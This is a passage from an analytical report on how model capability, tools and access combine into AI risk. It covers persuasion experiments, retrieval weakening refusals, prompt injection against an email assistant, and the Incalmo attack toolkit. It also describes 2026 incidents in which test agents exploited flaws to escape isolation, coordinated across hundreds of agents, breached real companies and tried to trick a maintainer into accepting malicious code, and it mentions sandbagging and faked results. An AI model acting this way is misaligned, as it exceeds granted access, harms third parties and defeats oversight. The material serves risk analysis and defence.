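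Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author, said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models can become "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This is true of the older version of GPT-4o, but the newer version was still nearly 3 points ahead. The small model would fall far below any compute limit meant for the most advanced systems, so it is a real example of the danger Vanschoren describes.

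More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims didn't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation, true or false, best predicted how persuasive it was.

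### Against debaters and fundraisers

These figures don't show whether a model gives a propagandist anything that a skilled human helper couldn't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of people, among them debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants weren't told whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

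| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours using a program that let them talk to the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

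The models' advantage came from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers slowed the models and limited their messages to about 55 words, the models only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A messaging service that limited the length and speed of replies might remove much of the advantage, though nobody has tested this outside the experiment.

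The researchers also let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

The models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The later figure matters more for lasting changes in belief, though the initial one matters more for an election held the day after the conversations.

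### Why a test can miss an ability

A low score may mean that the testers or users didn't get the best out of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat beginners using models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts averaged 22 percent, beginners with language models 28 percent, and the latest models on their own 55 to 61 percent. The models working alone were newer, so poor use doesn't explain the whole gap. But 40 percent of the language-model group at Active Site never uploaded a picture of their work, even though the models could read images. More practised users might have got more help.

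Stopping a test too early can also produce a low score, as small token budgets did in AISI's simulated network attack. In a trial that ends after eight weeks, someone who would have succeeded in the ninth counts as a failure.

Scoring can also hide an ability. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals to answer as zero in one of their virology tests. That is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would get, but it understates what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

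A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can't tell this from inability by the score alone. A model can easily recognise exam questions about weapons as a test, but a beginner's confused questions about dying cells look like ordinary use, so trials with real users probably reduce the problem without eliminating it. Testers can also briefly train the model on the task, rewarding correct answers. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability.

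### Why a high score can exaggerate the danger

A language model may provide help that is also available elsewhere. Of the beginners with language models, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the control group, who used websites and videos. Without the control group, the 69 percent figure would make the models seem more dangerous than they were. Tests that put questions only to a model have much the same problem, because a correct answer adds little danger if a search engine would have led to it too.

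Real projects also have obstacles that tests leave out. Active Site gave participants an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and tested the steps separately, with a simplified version of the DNA work. A criminal would have to buy the supplies without attracting attention, then make the steps work in sequence. If a model raises the chance of completing one step from 50 to 100 percent, but the rest of the plan succeeds one time in a thousand, the model doubles the chance of disaster, but only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000.

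Biologists disagree about how much protection these obstacles give. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in the Hindustan Times article, says that making a deadly agent isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) counters that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results partly support both views. Over half the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill that supposedly takes a mentor, but only about one in fifteen completed the whole core sequence.

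In cybersecurity, the missing obstacle is often an opponent, as it was on AISI's undefended practice networks.

The persuasion experiments measured real changes of mind, but the participants were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such conversations are hard to reproduce outside a survey, and that influence on a whole population may depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how persuasive it is. Running a model for one such conversation with each of a million voters would be cheap, but the voters would have to agree to spend over 230,000 hours in total.

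## How much do tools, databases and internet access add?

Language models have changed people's political opinions through chat alone, but a model can't read a company's files, pay a bill or delete a database unless someone gives it access. Tools that fetch text make some models more likely to answer harmful requests, and tools that take actions let a system do damage that a person would otherwise have to carry out. When researchers tested the same models with and without fetched documents, the effect ranged from almost nothing to a thirtyfold increase in unsafe answers. The danger from tools that take actions depends more on which permissions a system combines than on how many tools it has.

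### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a web page or a file by itself. The software around it does that, in a loop:

1. The software puts a list of tools into the context window, with a description of each and the details it needs. An email tool might need an address, a subject and a message.
2. The model reads the user's request and writes a request of its own in a fixed format, such as the name of a search tool and the words to search for.
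3. The software recognises this format, checks whether it may run the tool, and runs it.
4. The software adds the result to the context window as text.
5. The model reads the result and either writes another request or gives its answer.

The third step gives the operator the most control, because if the software doesn't run a request, nothing happens, however capable the model is. The fourth step creates a weakness, because it places text written by strangers beside the user's instructions. A web page can include instructions addressed to the model, which the model may follow. Researchers call this prompt injection.

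Some systems search a collection of documents for matches to the user's question and add the best ones to the prompt before the model responds. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### What each kind of access makes possible

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, classifies agents by the actions they can take. It uses actions rather than a list of products because many tools do the same job and a single tool can do several. For example, a connection to the code-sharing site GitHub can both read proposed changes and add new code.

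The table puts six kinds of access in rough order of how directly they affect the world.

| Access | Harm that becomes possible | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a private database | Secret or personal information reaches the wrong person | Reading changes nothing, but nobody can take back a leak |
| Searching the internet | The model finds harmful instructions, or reads text planted to mislead it | Software can clear the text from the window, but a user can't unlearn it |
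| Running code | The system damages its own computer or attacks others | Usually, on an isolated machine that the operator can reset; often not elsewhere |
| Changing files or accounts | Lost records, locked-out users, messages sent in someone's name | A backup can restore files, but sent messages are gone |
| Spending money | Theft, fraud or an expensive mistake | Banks can reverse some payments; cryptocurrency transfers are normally final |
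| Delegating to other agents | Many agents carry out one bad instruction, and it is harder to trace | Only as far as each agent's actions can be |

Some of these accidents have already happened. The AISI study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites agents in real use that deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients.

A model can also have several ways to reach the same data. As Stein notes, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if it has the user's login details, or by running code if it has an access key. An operator who removes the Drive tool but leaves the logged-in browser barely reduces the model's access to the Drive.

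### The same questions with and without documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether retrieving documents from a reputable source makes a model safer. They gave 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first with no documents and then with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched each question. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models.

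| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B (version 0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Overall, Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. Only 5.3 percent of the sets of paragraphs contained anything unsafe, so about four fifths of those unsafe answers followed harmless text. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. Models also added harmful details from their own training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

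Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, and Zephyr had rarely refused to begin with. Gemma 7B seemed to become slightly safer, but it correctly answered only 42.5 percent of harmless questions from documents, while every other model answered at least 63 percent correctly. An and colleagues conclude that Gemma's safety was deceptive, because it often refused when it had failed to find the answer.

### What it is about the page

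Adding documents to a prompt makes it longer, introduces a topic and may supply the answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these effects in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and gave them to eight downloadable models. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model received | Average score |
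|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request, with the page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in a later message | 2.44 |
| The request and the instruction to fetch the page together | 2.66 |
| The same, using only pages that argue or warn against the harmful act | 2.25 |
| The same, using only pages that directly help with it | 2.91 |
| The same, using pages on unrelated subjects | 1.72 |

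When the model fetched a relevant page while handling the request, the share of replies scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7 to 47.1 percent. Most of the increase in the average score, 0.67 of 0.86 points, also appeared when the researchers pasted the page in themselves. Nawal and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun acting on it by fetching the page.

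The strangest result came from warning pages. One model refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuating a building. The page contained no threat to copy, so the model must have supplied the wording. Nawal and colleagues think that a relevant page brings up the subject and the model fills in the harmful details from its training. When they masked the subject's key words on such pages, the models went back to refusing.

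Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran a cleaner test in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They wrote harmful questions whose answers they knew were in Wikipedia, then controlled which articles each model saw. The table gives the percentage of 346 questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Unrelated documents | Relevant, but without the answer | Including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
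| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

Every model also gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer, and the fewest when they were unrelated, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. LongSafety likewise found that relevant documents weakened refusals more than unrelated ones. But the low figures for unrelated documents are partly misleading, since the models often declined because they couldn't find the answer in the text. A user with better documents would have got more unsafe answers.

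Relevant documents without the answer left the rate of unsafe answers near or below its starting level for three models, slightly above it for Phi-4, and well above it for Qwen 2.5. Versions of Qwen 2.5 also account for most of the average increase from warning pages. They made up four of the eight models in that experiment, and their average score rose by 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Gemma 3 12B, which was in both studies, showed no clear increase in either. Harmless pages seem to be a serious problem for some models and a minor one for others, whereas pages that contain harmful help made every model in the three studies less safe.

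Commercial models can be much less affected. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, but raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. None of the three studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

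Anyone can read Wikipedia, so unsafe answers based on it add little danger. The increase in unsafe answers matters more when a company has connected the model to private files that the user shouldn't see.

### From chatbot to agent

Turning a model into an agent changes its instructions as well as its access. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five small models on their own, as agents that could search Wikipedia, and as agents that could search the web. The average refusal rate was lower for the Wikipedia agents than for the models on their own, falling from 97 to 80 percent on one set of harmful prompts and from 84 to 63 percent on another. The rates for web agents using the same agent software were only slightly lower, at 78 and 61 percent.

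Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining with broader access, but nearly all of the decline came when models gained access to Wikipedia. In a separate test on one model, a single retrieved document was enough to cause most of the drop. On prompts about social bias, some agents refused less often than versions of the same model deliberately modified not to refuse.

One possible reason is that instructions to search and summarise make the model treat a harmful request as a research task. The researchers told the agents to consider ethics and safety before searching and again before answering. This recovered about a third of the Wikipedia agents' lost refusals on one set of harmful prompts and somewhat under half on the other.

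Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report a larger change for QwQ-32B in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*. The model answered 7 percent of one set of harmful questions on its own and 49 percent as a research agent. But they counted any reply without certain refusal phrases as an answer, and they found smaller increases or none on other sets.

A model may also refuse before using a tool. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models harmful requests and let them decide whether to search. Six searched on at least a quarter of the requests, and only one searched on fewer than 5 percent.

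Safeguards outside the model can help too. A filter on finished answers cut the share of harmful answers to 5.1 percent with fetched pages and 3.6 percent without them. But its false-positive rate was 21 to 25 percent, so it would also block many acceptable answers.

These comparisons mainly measured what the systems wrote, so they can't show how much damage an agent would do with a bank account.

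### Three permissions that are dangerous together

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, warned in 2025 about agents that have access to private data, read text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker whose text reaches such an agent may be able to make it send them the private data. The attack fails if the agent lacks any of these three abilities.

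For each message an agent reads, the chance of a leak is roughly:

chance of a leak = P(hostile text) × P(model obeys it) × P(private data in reach) × P(a way out)

Suppose one message in 10,000 is hostile and the model follows one hostile message in 100. If the agent can always reach private data and always send messages, it leaks data once per million messages. A service that handled 100 million messages a day would leak data about 100 times a day. Training the model to ignore hostile text more reliably would reduce that number, and removing the agent's access to private data or its ability to send messages would reduce it to zero.

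For this reason, the number of tools is a poor guide to potential harm. An agent with 50 tools for looking up train times, weather and exchange rates has nothing private to leak. Adding an email tool to an agent with just two tools, one for reading a company's files and one for reading the web, increases potential harm far more than giving the first agent another 50 timetables. A single browser tool logged in to someone's email account can provide the whole combination, because it can read private messages, open strangers' pages and send replies.

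Stein similarly argues that an agent is more likely to encounter hostile instructions on the open web, and that it can act on them only if it has a tool for doing so.

Meta built on Willison's idea in its "Rule of Two". Under this rule, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

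### An email assistant, one permission at a time

A stranger could send an email that tells the recipient's AI assistant to find any password-reset emails and forward them. If the assistant can read new email, search old messages and send replies, it might do so before the recipient has seen the message.

Without permission to send, the assistant can still search the archive and write a draft, but the passwords stay in the mailbox unless the owner sends the draft. The stranger could still distort the summary that the owner reads. The operator also has to block less obvious ways to send data out. For example, if the assistant can open web links, it could put private information into the address of a page on the stranger's site.

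**Without the archive**, the assistant sees only the new message. It has no passwords to forward, but the stranger might get it to send an embarrassing reply in the owner's name. It is also less useful, because it can't check what the owner agreed to last month.

**Without strangers' email**, the assistant handles messages only from an approved list of colleagues. The hostile instruction never reaches the model, so in this case the assistant can safely keep its access to the archive and its ability to send email. The protection fails if someone takes over a colleague's account, and the owner has to deal with new customers personally.

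Each version prevents the theft but takes away something the owner probably wanted. Approval before sending is a compromise. The assistant keeps its access and a person checks each message, which works only while that person reads what they approve. Stein expects this checking to become hard work as more agents use general tools such as browsers, which can download a necessary file or a malicious one.

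The Rule of Two also doesn't cover other kinds of harm. An agent with no untrusted input can still delete its owner's records by mistake or send fraudulent emails on its owner's instructions.

### What 177,000 tools do

Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools released between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools by what they do, and human experts agreed with its main categories 81 percent of the time.

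About half of the tools (50.6 percent) only read or search, for example by looking up concert tickets. Another 13.4 percent help an agent analyse or plan, and 36.0 percent act, for example by editing files, sending cryptocurrency or controlling a mouse. Tools that act came to account for a disproportionate share of monthly downloads, rising from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 percent among tools released by registered companies.

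General tools, such as browsers and programs that control a whole computer, grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and 94 percent of those downloads involved tools that can act. Payment tools are still a small group, but the number of servers (packages of tools) that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and had to assume that someone who downloaded a server used every tool in it. The count leaves out private tools and the ready-made connections in commercial chatbots. The downloads may mostly show what software developers were trying out, since 90 percent of them were for software and IT work.

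The survey is good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that take actions, but weaker evidence of how dangerous those agents are, because it counts tools separately and doesn't show which ones an operator gave to the same agent. Two downloads of a browser tool also look identical in the data, even if one user logged the tool in to a bank and the other used it to test a website.

### When tools prevent harm

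Tools can also make a system safer, because they let a model look up an answer that it might otherwise invent. Yu and colleagues compared a small Llama model with and without search. On a scale from 1 to 5, search raised the quality of its answers from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions about Wikipedia and from 3.30 to 3.68 on questions about the wider web. On 250 harmless prompts, search did not measurably change how safe the answers were. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that extra tools helped most models complete ordinary computer tasks more accurately and in fewer steps.

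These benefits could reach many more people than the added risk does. Suppose a service answers a million questions, of which 1,000 are harmful requests, and search lowers its refusal rate for those requests from 97 to 80 percent, as in the Wikipedia test. It would answer 170 more harmful requests. If search also corrected one ordinary answer in a hundred, it would prevent nearly 10,000 errors.

The harms differ in severity, so comparing those totals doesn't show whether search made the service safer overall. Most of the 10,000 errors would be trivial, such as a wrong date, but a few might be wrong doses of medicine. The 170 harmful answers might mostly repeat what anyone can find online, but one might help somebody hurt a lot of people. To judge overall safety, an operator would need to know what its users ask about.

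A model can correct facts by reading sources, though, without permission to send messages, change files or spend money. A service that answers medical questions can search published research without access to patients' records or an email account. It would keep most of the gain in accuracy, and a hostile web page could still mislead it but couldn't make it leak a patient's file.

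## Can tools make up for weak capability, or capability for missing access?

Tools can partly make up for weak capability, and capability can partly make up for missing access. In 2025, supporting software let language models break into simulated company networks where they had failed almost completely with standard hacking tools. A year later, a newer model no longer needed that software on at least one of the networks. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep off the internet got onto it by exploiting security flaws, then broke into another company's systems. Those agents were not completely isolated to begin with.

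### What "capability times access" predicts

A simple way to combine the two factors is to multiply them:

potential harm ∝ capability × access

The formula works at the extremes. A very capable model that is only stored on a disk harms nobody, and a model that can't write a working command can't do much with a connection to a company's network. But the formula also treats capability and access as independent. This implies that a given tool should multiply every model's results by the same factor, and that a system's access should stay where its operator set it, however capable the model becomes.

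### Ten simulated networks

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether tools can make up for weak capability. They built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. One was a copy of the network at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach, and another was based on the attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel. In nine networks the goal was to steal all the important data, and in the pipeline network it was to reach the computers that control physical equipment.

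The researchers tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. In one set-up, a model wrote its own commands on a computer that already had all the necessary hacking tools. In the other, it worked through Incalmo, software that turns a general instruction, such as to scan a network, into the right commands. Anthropic, which took part in the research, compares Incalmo to a translator.

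A later version of the paper repeated the comparison on 40 networks with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Equipment | Networks with any success | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 networks, several models | Standard tools | 1 | 0 |
| 10 networks, several models | Incalmo | 9 | 5 |
| 40 networks, Sonnet 4 | Standard tools | 3 | 0 |
| 40 networks, Sonnet 4 | Incalmo | 37 | 9 |

"Any success" is a low bar because it requires only one stolen file or one captured computer in one attempt. The only success in the first row was the theft of one file out of 25. For the 40 networks, "completed" means that five attempts together captured every target. Even so, the gap between the two set-ups is far too wide to be due to chance.

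The layer mattered much more than model size. Smaller models with Incalmo completed five of the ten networks, while larger models without it completed none. On the copy of Equifax's network, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo stole the contents of every database. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4, a larger and newer model, stole only one file.

Incalmo also made the models' results more similar. In the later version, ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had some success on six to nine of the ten original networks. Weaker models could still be inefficient. In one attempt, Haiku 3.5 wasted 35 minutes by infecting the same 15 web servers twice.

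### The skill was in the tool

The Incalmo toolkit gave the models know-how rather than new access, since the standard set-up already included a computer that could reach the target network. Its first version came with five ready-made attacks, and Anthropic notes that the toolkit selected and used attacks automatically, without requiring any expertise from the model.

Singer and colleagues removed parts of the Incalmo layer to see which mattered. When models had to combine 19 smaller ready-made actions instead of giving general instructions, none of the ten models had any success on any of the ten networks. When models could still give general instructions but lost Incalmo's records of the network and its possible routes, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the full layer.

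The researchers also replaced Incalmo's ready-made parts with Sonnet 3.5, so that the model had to carry out its own instructions. With every part replaced, it failed on all three test networks. With only one part replaced, it could still succeed on all three, depending on which part. Sonnet 3.5 could plan an attack and carry out some of it, but not all of it.

Incalmo made up for weak capability because its designers had built the missing capability into it, which also limits what such a tool can do. The attacks used flaws that were already public, and nobody was defending the test networks. Anthropic adds that the researchers built some parts of Incalmo with these networks in mind, so an attacker would have to add new tools to threaten real networks.

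The comparison may also understate what the models could do without the layer. In the later version, each attempt lasted at most 75 minutes, and the most expensive one with Incalmo used about 5.8 million tokens. No agent finished AISI's simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Sonnet 4 might have got further with standard tools given more time to correct its failed commands.

### How long the advantage lasted

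A year after the first Incalmo paper, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the toolkit (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*). On the copy of Equifax's network, Sonnet 4.5 stole all the simulated personal data using only standard tools. In Anthropic's comparison, Sonnet 3.5 had the same tools but stopped before finding a target.

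A reader's comment under Schneier's article quotes Anthropic as saying that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts on that network. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. If it is 40 percent, even a perfect tool could multiply it by only 2.5, whereas Incalmo turned the older models' almost complete failure into complete success. So a tool adds much less once a model has the skill that the tool contains, contrary to the simple formula, which predicts that the tool multiplies every model's results by the same factor.

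The Incalmo toolkit's advantage on the copy of Equifax's network began to shrink within about a year, but Sonnet 4.5 still needed the toolkit on most of the test networks. One company's results on these networks are too little evidence for a general rule about how long such advantages last.

Tools can still make a large difference on harder targets. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test that the consulting firm Booz Allen published in September 2026. The 18 models tested had to find software flaws and break into a defended network without any supporting software. Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, while Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task.

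This suggests that as models outgrow one set of tools, better tools can help them with harder tasks. The evidence is weaker than the Incalmo study's, because The Next Web gives no score for Sonnet 5 with the added software and Booz Allen sells a product for stopping such attacks.

### Intended access and actual access

The second prediction was that a model's access would stay within the limits its operator set. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), Anthropic (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026) and AISI (*Incident Report*) each disclosed that models in their cybersecurity tests had targeted real companies or people.

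| Who ran the test | Intended access | Actual access | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal service for installing software, but no internet | The internet, other companies' systems and part of OpenAI's own network | The models' ability to exploit security flaws |
| Anthropic | No internet | The internet | A misconfiguration |
| AISI | The internet, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off | The same | AISI's decision to allow access, combined with behaviour it hadn't expected |

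Only in the first case did capability make up for access that an operator had withheld.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, as well as login details for its internal messaging platform. Some of the agents copied private test data into a public dataset. They also gained full control of a computer cluster that OpenAI uses for research. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

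Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. Together, the agents reached some goals that they couldn't have reached alone.

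The agents therefore gained access that OpenAI had withheld, both to the internet and to each other, and access to each other made the internet access more useful. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, but fixing one route wasn't enough to restore the limits, and agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

But the agents started with some access, because they could use the service for installing software, which had its own limited internet connection. The breach shows that a capable system can turn a little access into much more, but not that a system with no connection could do the same.

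In these tests, OpenAI had also left out some of its usual protections, including a program it often uses to read its models' written reasoning and flag signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the program's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate in hindsight, and outsiders may not have checked it. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

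### Three organisations reached by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

The three organisations suffered different kinds of damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.
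- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An experimental model broke into another company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

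The models didn't need unusual skill to get this access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests had left the internet connection open, and Anthropic says the models used basic techniques against the organisations. The models' instructions also wrongly stated that they had no internet access. This didn't limit what they could reach, and it contributed to their mistaking the real systems they found for part of a simulation.

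### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs it found 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

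Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. All seven had internet access, so access alone can't explain the difference. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and the percentages are rough.

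Mistakes in the test contributed too. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's misconfiguration would probably have mattered less two years earlier as well, when Sonnet 3.5 could steal only one file from ten undefended networks. These two incidents fit the multiplication formula well, because the same access became more dangerous as capability rose. OpenAI's doesn't, because the models' capability changed their access. A better formula for such cases is:

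potential harm ∝ capability × (access granted + access the system can obtain)

The last term depends on capability and is the idea behind Sharkey and colleagues' "reachable capabilities". It is also hard to measure before something goes wrong. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face breach was therefore not the only case of its kind, but we can't calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many runs had none.

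### When withholding tools limits harm

The case for relying on withheld tools is that a model can't act without something to carry out its requests, whether or not it behaves well. Some limits on access did hold in 2026. Anthropic ran its tests on computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customers' data, and the incidents didn't affect either. AISI's agents stayed off its other systems, but this is weaker evidence because none of them tried to get in.

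How long such a limit lasts depends on what the operator withholds. A specialised tool like Incalmo mostly contains know-how, which a better model may already have or be able to write for itself, so keeping the tool from attackers gives only temporary protection. Withholding an account or a network connection can last longer, because knowing more about computers doesn't give a model someone else's password or a missing cable. The model has to find a flaw in the system or a person who will help.

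More capable models are better at exploiting software flaws and persuading people, which is the case against relying on withheld tools. The barrier between a model and the internet is usually software, and in OpenAI's tests the agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. People can also be a barrier, as when someone refused the malicious code in AISI's incident. But language models have proved more persuasive than expert human debaters in text conversations, so an operator can't assume that the next person will refuse.

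A barrier also has to work every time. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of getting past it, then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. With ten agents, the chance that at least one gets through is 0.1 percent. With 20,000 agents, it is 86 percent. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the breach. An agent that gets through can also tell the others how, so one success can be enough for many of them.

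A model's tendencies matter as much as its capabilities. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions) as a failure of security. In later tests, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service. In the example above, dividing p by 100 would cut the chance of a breakout among 20,000 agents from 86 to 2 percent.

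All three organisations were testing models without some of the safeguards that protect public products, so the incidents don't show how often ordinary users' agents would do such things. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did. But someone who steals a model or downloads one with open weights can leave out such safeguards, and the model is then limited only by the access they give it and any further access it can obtain.

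Withholding access is most reliable when the operator removes the connection itself, checks that it is gone, and makes sure that nothing else the model can reach is connected. For example, a law firm could have a model summarise confidential letters on a computer with no network hardware. The model could still mislead the lawyer who reads the summary, but it couldn't send the letters to anyone, however good it was at hacking. If the firm lets the model download software through a filter, the letters' safety depends on that filter, and the firm would have to test the filter again whenever it switched to a more capable model.

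## Which of these measures do laws and company policies use?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which models or developers need closer attention. The largest AI companies rely instead on tests of what a model can do. Access is used less, although European regulators may consider a model's tools, and companies may restrict its functions once tests show a dangerous ability. None of these rules treats a large context window as a sign of danger.

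| Instrument | What it measures | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, automatic presumption | Training compute | Whether the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply, unless the developer can rebut the presumption |
| EU AI Act, decision by the European Commission | Parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, tested capability (including autonomy and tools), number of users | Whether the same rules apply to a model that the presumption misses |
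| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Context window, parameters and other facts about the model | Nothing about risk; developers give the information to companies that build on the model |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Training compute and the developer's revenue | Which developers have the laws' main duties |
| Policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Tested capability in dangerous fields | Which safeguards the company applies |

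### The European limit of 10^25 operations

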